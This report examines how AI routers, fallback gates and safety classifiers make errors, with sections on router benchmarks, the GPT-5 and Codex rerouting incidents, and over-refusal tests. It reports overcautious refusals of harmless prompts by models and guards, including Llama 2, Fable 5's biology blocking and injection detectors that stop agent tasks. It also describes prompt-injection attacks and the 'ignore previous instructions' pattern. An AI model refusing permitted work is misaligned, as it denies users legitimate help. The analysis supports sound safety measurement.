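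Chains still have a slight lead. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 chains, four direct models built for speech and six language models extended to accept audio, on 16 benchmarks and 13 language pairs. The chains were the most reliable overall. Native speakers also rated one leading system of each type, and gave the chain 81.7 out of 100, the extended language model 80.4 and the direct speech model 78.3. That margin is small for a test with 60 items in each of eight translation directions, and the chain beat the extended language model in only five directions. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) reports that chains also performed best at the 2025 edition of IWSLT, a yearly speech translation contest, and cites this as one reason for entering another chain in 2026.

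The choice of transcriber can matter far more than whether the system is a chain. Papi and colleagues connected the same translator, Aya, to two transcribers, Whisper and Seamless. On clean English recordings, both chains scored 93.2 out of 100 on an automatic quality scale. On clips from online videos, which were longer and had background noise, the Whisper chain scored 66.2 and the Seamless chain 36.6. Testing only on clean speech would not have revealed this difference.

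To test chaining itself more fairly, Papi and colleagues compared Qwen3-Omni, which accepts audio directly, with chains that transcribed the speech and then translated it with the same underlying language model. Qwen3-Omni beat the best chain on five of seven measures, by at most 1.4 points, and lost on the other two by at most 0.6. The comparison slightly favors the chains because the best one is picked separately for each measure, but Qwen3-Omni had extra training on speech. When the language model is the same, writing out a transcript seems to reduce translation quality, though not by much on clean speech.

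Newer work suggests that the chains' lead may not last. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), Qwen3-Omni had the highest text quality of four systems when translating into English on one benchmark. Its spoken translations from English also sounded more natural, scoring 4.32 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.66 and 2.41 for the two chains. *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs* (2025) found that, with more training data, a single model improved more steadily when prompted to translate directly than when prompted to transcribe first and then translate.

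Errors pass down a chain most visibly when the audio is noisy. Papi and colleagues inspected the output and found that transcribers often produced words nobody had spoken, and that the translators repeated or amplified these errors. Most of the extended language models held up at least as well as the chains. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) found the opposite for answering questions about speech and classifying it. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, the stronger chain lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across the tests, while the single models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on the tests of sentiment and common sense.

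The two studies used different models, but their different tasks may also explain why their results disagree. How much harm a transcription error does depends on what the next stage has to do with the text. A listener can identify the topic of a news report after missing several words, but a single missed word can spoil a translation.

Billa's comparison also shows how easy it is to blame the wrong component. Billa compared Ultravox, one of the single models, with a chain containing the same language model. When both misclassified a news report, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, and in 81% of those shared errors the transcript was correct. In those cases the language model had made the mistake, so removing the transcriber would not have fixed it.

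### What carries over to safety gates

Lost information is a problem for gates too. A fallback model that takes over mid-answer is in a similar position to the translator, because it has to work without the main model's reasoning. The effect should again depend on the task. A fallback model can probably finish a summary, but it may have to restart a difficult debugging job.

Later stages of a safety system can also become tuned to the errors of earlier ones. If a developer trains a second-stage classifier on the requests that the first stage flags and then installs a more accurate first stage, the second stage will receive a different mix of requests from the one it was trained on. Its error rate on the old mix is a poor guide to how it will perform on the new one, so the developer has to test the two stages together.

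A gate can improve by its own measure and still make results worse for users, as the depth model did. In the previous section's example, a gate that sent a random 5% of harmless requests to a weaker model lowered overall accuracy by 0.48 points. Suppose a new version flags only 3% of harmless requests, but all of them are hard ones, on which the two models' accuracy differs by 40 points. The false positive rate has fallen by two-fifths, but the loss in overall accuracy has risen to 1.2 points.

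The replacement method works for gates when every test request is harmless. The correct decision is then always to let the request through, so switching the gate off has the same effect as replacing its decisions with correct ones. When some requests are harmful, the effects differ, because a perfect gate would still block those requests.

Speech translation is an imperfect comparison because its components serve a different purpose. A transcriber exists to help the translator, so engineers can tune it for whatever produces the best translations, but a gate tuned only to maximize completed tasks would never block anything. Even a bad transcript usually gives the translator something to work with, whereas the main model receives nothing when a gate refuses a request.

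Finkel and colleagues' remedy doesn't transfer easily to gates either. A wrong grammatical analysis does no damage if the other samples outvote it. But if a gate lets a harmful request through in one sample out of ten, the main model may answer it in full, and a later vote can't help once the user has read the answer. A gate can pass its uncertainty to another classifier before anyone sees an answer, as the two-stage designs do, but the system must eventually decide whether to release the answer.

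## Experiments and incidents with routers

A router's mistakes are easier to measure than a safety classifier's. Researchers can run every model on every test question, see which models answer correctly, and compare the router with a perfect one that always picks a model that answered correctly.

### How a router decides

A router scores each request and compares the score with a threshold to choose a model. The score may estimate how difficult the request is, how confident a model is in its answer, or how sensitive the subject is. A router with several models often predicts each model's chance of answering correctly, subtracts a penalty for cost and picks the model with the highest result. For example, a strong model might have a 90% chance of being right and cost 10 cents, while a weak one has an 80% chance and costs 1 cent. If the router subtracts one point for each cent, the strong model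 scores 80 and the weak one 79, so the router picks the strong model. Raising the penalty to two points for each cent changes the scores to 70 and 78, and the router picks the weak model instead.

A predictive router chooses a model before any model has answered, based only on the request. A cascade router sends the request to a cheap model first and escalates to a stronger one if the answer looks unreliable. It can use the first answer to decide, but the operator pays for that answer even when the system discards it. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) combined the two methods and found that success depended critically on how well the system could estimate answer quality.

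Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, introduced the cascade for commercial language models. A small trained model scores each answer, and the system accepts the answer or tries the next model. They reported matching the best single model at up to 98% lower cost, though a worked example in *FrugalGPT* gives a saving of 80%, according to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026). RouteLLM (2024), an early predictive router, chooses between one strong and one weak model. It learns from data comparing models' answers, according to *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026).

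### The gap to a perfect router

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten routing methods in *LLMRouterBench*. One part of the test used 20 small models of similar size, so a router could improve results only by sending each question to the model best suited to it. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores.

| How the system chose a model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
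| at random | 48.8% |
| the best single model every time | 68.0% |
| the best router | 71.9% |
| the best model for each dataset, picked in hindsight | 73.1% |
| a perfect router | 91.6% |

The best router gained about 4 points over using one model for everything, while a perfect router would have gained nearly 24. The best router scored about as well as picking one model for each dataset. This suggests that routers can distinguish a math question from a coding question but can't predict which model will answer a particular math question correctly.

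Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found much the same with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best versions were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than a perfect router, and the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the leading methods simply looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. Two good routers could disagree on as many as 70% of questions and still score almost the same, because each beat the other about equally often. Training on more than ten times as much data, with a larger network to read the questions, raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points and left a 13-point gap to a perfect router.

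Part of the gap comes from luck. Language models give different answers on different tries, and a perfect router gets credit if any model happened to succeed. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question. If their results are independent, at least one succeeds 65% of the time, but no router that picks one model in advance can do better than 10%. Chen estimated that, with 11 open models, this effect added 0.4 points to the perfect router's score on school math, 3.5 on harder math and 5.1 on graduate-level science.

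When Lu and colleagues ran each model ten times on each question and used the majority result, the perfect router's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which is too little to explain most of the gap. The larger obstacle seems to be that the text of a question contains too little information about which model will fail on it.

Commercial routers have the same difficulty. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 questions. They compared each router with a baseline that chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, in the proportion that matched the router's average cost. No router beat the baseline. In 13 settings the router did significantly worse, by 1.4 to 10.5 points. In the other, a router fitted to the researchers' own training questions did about as well as the baseline.

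The baseline did so well because its cheap model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, cost 96% less than Opus 5 and was only 1.6 points less accurate. Even a wrong choice between the two therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, as the formula for accuracy loss in the theory section implies. Wang and colleagues also built their own router for the same two models, and it did no better than chance. They tested single benchmark questions, and the accuracy gap between the models might be larger on a long agent task.

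Some routers save money. The best one in the tests by Li and colleagues matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, and *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) reports a cascade that beat GPT-5 by 2.17 points at 31.6% lower cost. But in Li's tests, FrugalGPT struggled to save money without losing accuracy, although its developers had reported large savings. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, though it chose from a different set of models.

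### Which requests go to the wrong model

Most of the gap comes from hard questions, which Lu and colleagues defined as those that only a few of the available models answered correctly. These questions made up between 8.5% and 43.2% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. On them, the routers kept choosing whichever model was strongest overall, even when a normally weaker one was right. Li's tests included 410 questions that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly. One of the best routers got only 24.6% of these right, though choosing a model at random would have got at most 15%.

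Developers may also build routers that neglect the hardest questions, because such routers score better on the usual measure of success. Wang and colleagues explain this with the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *θ*)), where *θ* is the AI model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. The table applies the formula to a weak AI model with an ability of 0 and a strong one with an ability of 2.

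| Question | Weak model | Strong model | Gain from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy (*d* = −3) | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| moderately hard (*d* = 1) | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| very hard (*d* = 5) | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4 points |

A router that maximizes accuracy per dollar will therefore send moderately hard questions to the strong model and the hardest ones to the weak model. This barely changes benchmark scores, since both models usually fail the hardest questions, but a user with a very hard problem may still learn something from the strong model's attempt. Such a router will also tend to use the strong model where its answers are short, because short answers cost less. Questions with longer answers tended to be harder, yet five of the 14 commercial settings tended to send them to cheaper models.

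Wording also affects routers' choices. In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that commercial routers and several academic ones often chose a different model when a question was paraphrased or contained typing errors. *OrchestraBench* (2026) tested a router that relied on surface cues. It was right in all 16 cases where the cues matched what the task required and wrong in all ten where they were missing or misleading. A simple program that read the task description got those ten right. The test was small and deliberately a worst case, but a safety classifier that reacts to a word such as "exploit" could fail in the same way.

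Sending an easy question to an expensive model costs only money. If a predictive router sends a hard question to a weak model, that model usually can't pass it on. The user can ask again or pick another model if the product offers a choice and shows which model answered. In a cascade, a stronger model can replace a bad answer, but only if the score shows that it is bad.

Agents have more chances to recover. *AgentRouter* (2026) describes a system that picks a model for each step of a task and then grades the finished work. If the grade is too low, the strongest model redoes the failed steps, which happened in fewer than 4% of runs. This requires a reliable way to grade the work. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single step is correct, because several paths can lead to the same goal. Its router therefore uses how much the weak and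 strong models are likely to disagree about the next action.

### When a model's confidence is a good enough signal

The simplest way to run a cascade is to use the cheaper model's own confidence. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes the standard version for classifiers, which accepts the first model that assigns a high enough probability to its most likely answer. This requires no extra training.

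Low confidence is useful only if the next model is likely to do better. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for how much accuracy a cascade of two models gains by escalating the least confident answers instead of the same number at random, averaged over all escalation rates:

gain = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)(*A*₁ − ½) − *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)(*A*₂ − ½)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of questions that the cheap and strong models get right. *A*₁ is the chance that the cheap model was more confident on a random question it got right than on a random one it got wrong. *A*₂ is the chance that the cheap model was more confident on a random question the strong model got right than on a random one the strong model got wrong. If *A*₁ or *A*₂ is ½, the confidence score is no better than a coin toss at telling those two groups of questions apart.

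Suppose the cheap model gets 60% right, the strong one gets 80% right, and *A*₁ is 0.8. If the cheap model's confidence is unrelated to the strong model's success, *A*₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 7.2 points. If the cheap model has low confidence mainly on questions that are hard for both, *A*₂ might also be 0.8, and the gain falls to 2.4 points. The score detects the cheap model's errors equally well in both cases, but in the second the router escalates many questions that the strong model also gets wrong.

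Bouchard tested nine ways of deciding when to escalate a query to the next model, using eight models and five benchmarks. Cascades of two models beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points. Allowing three, four or five models didn't improve results in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the confidence score was very accurate and reflected only the current model's errors. The benefit disappeared when the score also reflected difficulty shared by all the models.

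Some models' confidence is useless for routing. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had small models state their confidence in an educational assessment task. A cascade that started with a small Claude model matched the large model's results at 76% lower cost. A small Gemini model reported nearly full confidence in every decision, so its confidence could not be used to choose which cases to escalate. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), models' implied estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Four of the models were overconfident in 75% to 92% of the conditions tested.

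Developers can do better by using the small model's internal states. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) combined these with a prediction of the large model's confidence, which cut escalations by up to 42.5%. Developers have to test any routing signal on their particular pair of models, because a signal that works for one pair may fail for another.

### The GPT-5 launch

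When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, a router chose which version of the model answered. VentureBeat listed four versions, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. The router was supposed to recognize requests that needed more reasoning, but it failed on the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the router had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day," which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

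According to *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, the router kept choosing weaker versions unless users added phrases such as "think harder." Users who didn't know this could easily mistake a broken router for a bad model. Altman did not say how many requests had gone to the wrong version. He said that OpenAI was adjusting the router's decision boundary and would make it clearer which model was answering. OpenAI also let Plus subscribers keep the older GPT-4o, and The Decoder (2025) reported that users could now select GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro directly.

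The router got more people to use reasoning models. According to The Decoder, Altman said that their use rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. But on December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan, according to a release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience, but reasoning models also cost the company more to run.

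OpenAI has since given users more control. Paying users can turn automatic switching on or off, according to a 2026 OpenAI help page. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a "Think" button that free users can press for harder questions.

### Emotional conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that reacted to the subject of a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics," the system might switch to a reasoning model or a GPT-5 model designed to take extra care (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had first described the system as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress," a much narrower trigger.

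Many users objected, especially those who had chosen GPT-4o. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the router off, and quoted one who complained of "silent overrides." Others welcomed the safeguard, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. The replacement model may well have been more capable than the one the user had picked, so an accuracy benchmark might show no loss, even though users had lost control over which model they were talking to.

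OpenAI does not appear to have published how often this router misjudged a message. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 3 update to the default model reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. That figure measures the quality of the answers, not how many ordinary conversations the router diverted.

OpenAI gave itself 120 days to refine the system. With the December change, it also stopped routing distressed free users to specialized models, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then scheduled GPT-4o, the model many of the objectors wanted to keep, for removal from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

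### Suspected hacking in Codex

The third case is closest to the fallback in Claude Fable, because a false positive gave the user a weaker model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding product Codex, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model was highly capable in cybersecurity, but was treating it as such as a precaution. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards included automated monitoring and Trusted Access, a program that gives approved users the advanced capabilities.

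Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that classifiers monitored each conversation for signs of suspicious cyber activity, and that a flag sent the entire request to the less capable GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute everything from that user's account.

When OpenAI announced Trusted Access, it acknowledged that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone fixing the software or from someone planning to attack it. Vaughan wrote that ordinary development work often triggered the classifier and that users had reported dozens of false positives. Those reports can't establish an error rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many requests the classifier handled correctly. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rate.

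Some users discovered the switch only by investigating. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber reported that the new model had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs, and an entry from February 12 listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. Other users attributed some of the rerouting that week to a bug that OpenAI had since fixed. By April, according to Vaughan, Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request, and the response logs identified the model. Users whose accounts OpenAI had restricted could apply for Trusted Access or wait for the restriction to end.

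Vaughan (2026) reported in July that Codex was still sending flagged requests to GPT-5.2, although its main model was now GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.2 dated from December 2025, so even if the classifier's false positive rate had stayed the same, each mistake probably hurt users more than it had in February.

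## Tests with harmless prompts: what gets blocked, and whose requests

Researchers can estimate a system's error rate by sending it prompts they know to be harmless and counting how many it refuses. User complaints like those about Codex can't establish that rate.

Systems rarely refuse everyday prompts, so most of these tests use harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process uses the same verb as a question about murder, but it is about stopping a computer program. A good test pairs such prompts with truly harmful ones that differ by only a few words, because otherwise a system that answered everything would get a perfect score.

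### Refusals by the main model

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and the private details of fictional characters. They then changed a few words in these prompts to make 200 unsafe ones, and judged every model answer themselves.

Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did worst. It fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that were safe only because of their setting, such as a question about how to build a weapon in Minecraft. The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation, was part of the cause. Without it, Llama 2 fully refused 14% of the safe prompts. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters. A small model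 from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it answered even the most unsafe ones.

Within a year, newer models could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of new ones in *OR-Bench*. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts and turned each into five meant to be harmless, and three other models voted on whether these were safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts.

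Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

The automated vote lets some harmful prompts through. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those labeled safe would still be harmful. A refusal rate of 1% or 2% on this benchmark could therefore consist largely of correct refusals. The share of mislabeled prompts is probably higher in the hard set, because Cui and colleagues filled it with prompts that several leading models had refused.

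Newer tests in biology suggest that a model can refuse dangerous requests without refusing many harmless ones. Weidener and Brkić (2026) wrote 141 prompts for *RefusalBench*, in matched groups that kept the task the same and changed only the biological risk. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They measured how well each model told the risk levels apart with Youden's J, the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the best J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models. Most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, but how often they answered dangerous ones differed by more than 90 percentage points.

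Companies usually put gates in front of their models, so some of the refusals in these biology tests may have come from a gate rather than the model. Testing a gate by itself avoids this ambiguity.

### Guard models tested separately

Many developers release their safety classifiers as separate guard models or detectors that anyone can put in front of a main model. One common type looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. A typical attack tells the model to ignore its previous instructions.

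Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, suspected that detectors reacted to single words such as "ignore." They compared word frequencies in attacks and in ordinary prompts, picked 113 words typical of attacks, and had a language model write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. One example is a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. Four open detectors each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the 339 sentences in the resulting test, NotInject.

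Newer guards flag far fewer of these sentences. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite, the most affected guard, flagged 1.8% and 10.6%. But guards like Qwen3Guard detect harmful content in general, so the word "ignore" is less relevant to them than to an injection detector.

The same guard can block few harmless prompts in one test and many in another. ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts in NotInject and none of the harmless legal prompts in *Poly-Guard* (2025), where Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail flagged 11.3% of one set and 5.5% of another. Yet *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guards, lists the ShieldGemma models among those with severe over-refusal. The prompts in *TRACE* may be much closer to the line between safe and harmful, or its testers may have configured the guards differently. PolyGuard-8B,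 one of the more balanced guards in that comparison, wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe prompts and missed 9.6% of unsafe ones.

Reported block rates also depend on what is counted. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard blocked 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed put an 8-billion-parameter guard in front of Vicuna, 35% of 400 OR-Bench prompts went unanswered. Their count includes prompts that Vicuna itself refused, and the two samples may differ in difficulty. On another 100 harmless prompts, Vicuna alone refused 8% and Vicuna with the guard refused 26%, so the guard added 18 percentage points.

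An agent's detector mostly reads the output of tools, such as search results, calendar entries and confirmation messages. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran the correct tool calls for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. With no attacker present, all 339 outputs were harmless. Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The table shows six of the 15 detectors. In the table, "ordinary text" means emails, web pages and software documentation.

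| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | Tool outputs flagged | Tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A detector's error rate on ordinary text did not predict its error rate on tool outputs. Sentinel flagged nearly five times as much ordinary text as ProtectAI v2 but stopped far fewer tasks. PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence. But detectors that flagged more tool outputs in one agent benchmark, AgentDojo, also tended to flag more in another, τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

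The tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each. At ProtectAI v2's rate of 30.1%, the formula for repeated checks gives 71% of tasks stopped, close to the actual 69.1%. For Prompt Guard 1, the formula gives 74%, but the actual figure was 53.6%, so its false flags must have been more concentrated in certain tasks.

Li and Liu had trained their own detector, also called InjecGuard, to avoid false alarms on trigger words. It averaged over 83% accuracy across ordinary prompts, attacks and NotInject. Liu found that it returned the same scores as PIGuard on every input. Although InjecGuard did well on trigger words, it would therefore have stopped about 60% of these agent tasks.

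### 120 questions put to Fable 5

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is a small outside test of Fable 5's gates on school and university questions, from around the time of the model's launch in June 2026. It appeared on a pseudonymous website with no author, institution or date, but it describes its method in full and lists question files, results and scripts that would allow others to repeat the test.

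The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for AI models. The tester sent each question to Fable 5 in a separate session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and told the model to reply with only the letter of the answer. A question counted as blocked if the tool returned a usage-policy error. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8, tested in the same way, answered all 120.

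The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for each subject, calculated from the counts by Wilson's method.

| Subject | Blocked | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 15 each | 0–20% each |
| computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–20% |
| college medicine | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
| college chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36–80% |
| virology | 11 of 15 | 48–89% |
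| high-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80–100% |

Samples of 15 are large enough to show that the gates treated biology very differently from mathematics, because a split of 15 to 0 would almost never happen if the two subjects had the same block rate. Samples this small can't show that a subject has no false positives, since 15 prompts in a row could plausibly pass even with a true block rate of 10%.

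The samples are also too small to support the test's most striking claim, that the gates blocked high-school biology more often than virology. If both subjects had the same true rate, a difference at least as large as 15 against 11 would occur about one time in ten. The intervals are also calculated as if the questions were a random sample, but the tester took the first 15 in each file.

The overall block rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 60 questions on biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, and none of the 60 on other subjects. If the test had covered only those four subjects, the overall rate would have been 72%. If someone asked about those four subjects 2% of the time, the same block rates would mean that about 1.4% of their questions were blocked.

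Anthropic later confirmed that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so the test measured a deliberately wide safety margin. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 would not by itself prove that a gate was responsible, because the two are different models. The biology results describe only the launch version, because Anthropic's August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. By September, Anthropic listed biology among the classifiers with its lowest false positive rates, though those rates don't count dual-use requests that it means to block.

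A much larger study supports the finding about biology. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, sent Fable 5 thousands of medical questions through the API. The model refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions styled on the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of 1,122 requests to suggest a diagnosis for a rare disease. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% on these tests.

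About 92% of the refused licensing questions were on basic science, such as how a cell works, compared with 45% of the answered ones. This means Fable 5 refused about 30% of the basic-science questions but only 3% of the clinical ones, such as how to treat a patient. This fits the smaller test, in which high-school biology questions were blocked.

The result for computer security is harder to generalize. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. With a true refusal rate near that, the smaller test would almost never have had 15 passes out of 15, so the two tests must have used different kinds of requests. The smaller test's write-up suggests that the cybersecurity gate might react to code and operations instead of textbook concepts.

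In the Claude apps, a blocked question would have gone to Opus 4.8, which can probably handle high-school biology about as well as Fable 5. The Claude Code sessions showed only an error. The author warns that when one agent hands work to others, a single such error can halt the whole session.

### Whose requests get blocked

The best-known evidence that classifiers treat some groups of users worse than others comes from detecting toxic (rude or abusive) social media posts. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets, according to a summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). Part of the bias came from the people who labeled the training data. Annotators were significantly less likely to call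 a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably written in.

Such a classifier can penalize a group without any mention of race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that features of the dialect alone can trigger extra flags.

Commercial services have also treated groups unequally. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw. In a test with 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service labeled 385 of the 400 as toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones, or 93%. Its false positive rate on the full dataset, which covered many groups, was 39%.

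The services often treated a group's name as a sign of hate. They also wrongly flagged slurs that group members used among themselves, and replies that argued against hate speech. Jigsaw's service had a false positive rate of only 1.2% on the same dataset, but it missed 75% of the hateful statements. Hartmann and colleagues ran these tests in 2024, so the services may have changed since.

Main models can make similar mistakes. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of prompts in a benchmark containing only harmless ones. In one case, the writer said that Judaism was their heritage and identity, and the model treated the statement as potentially discriminatory.

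Recent evidence on guard models is mostly about language. Sabadin and colleagues ran three guards on hate-speech tests in 11 languages. The harmless cases included people quoting hate speech to condemn it, and the harmful ones were implicit, with no slurs or swearing. The table shows results for two of the guards in four of the languages. The Hindi was written in Latin letters, as many people type it.

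| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both guards had their lowest false positive rates in Hindi, but they also let through a much larger share of the hate because they handle the language so poorly. Qwen3Guard could barely tell hateful from harmless Hindi text, so raising or lowering its threshold would not help Hindi speakers much. An audit that reported only false positives would miss this problem and make both guards seem to treat Hindi speakers best.

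The rates are high partly because these guards are meant to judge requests to an AI model, not social media posts, and because every harmless case resembled hate speech.

Some guards block harmless prompts far more often in certain languages. The smaller version of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) flagged about two-thirds of safe prompts in both Indic and Southeast Asian languages, compared with an average of 24% across its language groups. If the errors were independent, a user who sent two harmless prompts in either group would have about a one-in-nine chance of getting both through. The developers attribute the problem to limited safety training data in those languages. The larger version averaged 19% and had a slightly milder form of the same problem.

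A change of language doesn't always raise false positives by much. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards for AI agents in several languages and found that the false positive rate of five small general-purpose guards rose by an average of only 0.9 points in Swahili and Amharic. The effect of language seems to depend heavily on the gate and its training data.

Comparing many groups also produces gaps by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a classifier with the same 10% error rate in ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the measured error rates of the best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 points. With 400 cases each, the gap was still 4.6 points. A test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points worse than the rest, and about 800 if the difference is 5 points.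 A sample of 15 per group would be nearly useless for detecting such differences.

### From test prompts to ordinary use

People decide which prompts count as harmless, and they don't always agree. In the French part of the hate-speech tests, native-speaking annotators labeled as hateful 55% of the cases that were supposed to be harmless. A guard that flagged those cases would be scored as making false positives, even though the annotators also considered them hateful.

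Test creators also choose harmless prompts that they expect to be wrongly refused or flagged. OR-Bench's hard set contains only prompts that earlier models had refused, so a high refusal rate on it is partly a result of that selection. NotInject may instead understate false positives on realistic and more varied text, because every sentence in it contains known trigger words. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) credits NotInject's creators with noting this limitation. For example, the Password-updated message that PIGuard flagged contains no obvious attack language.

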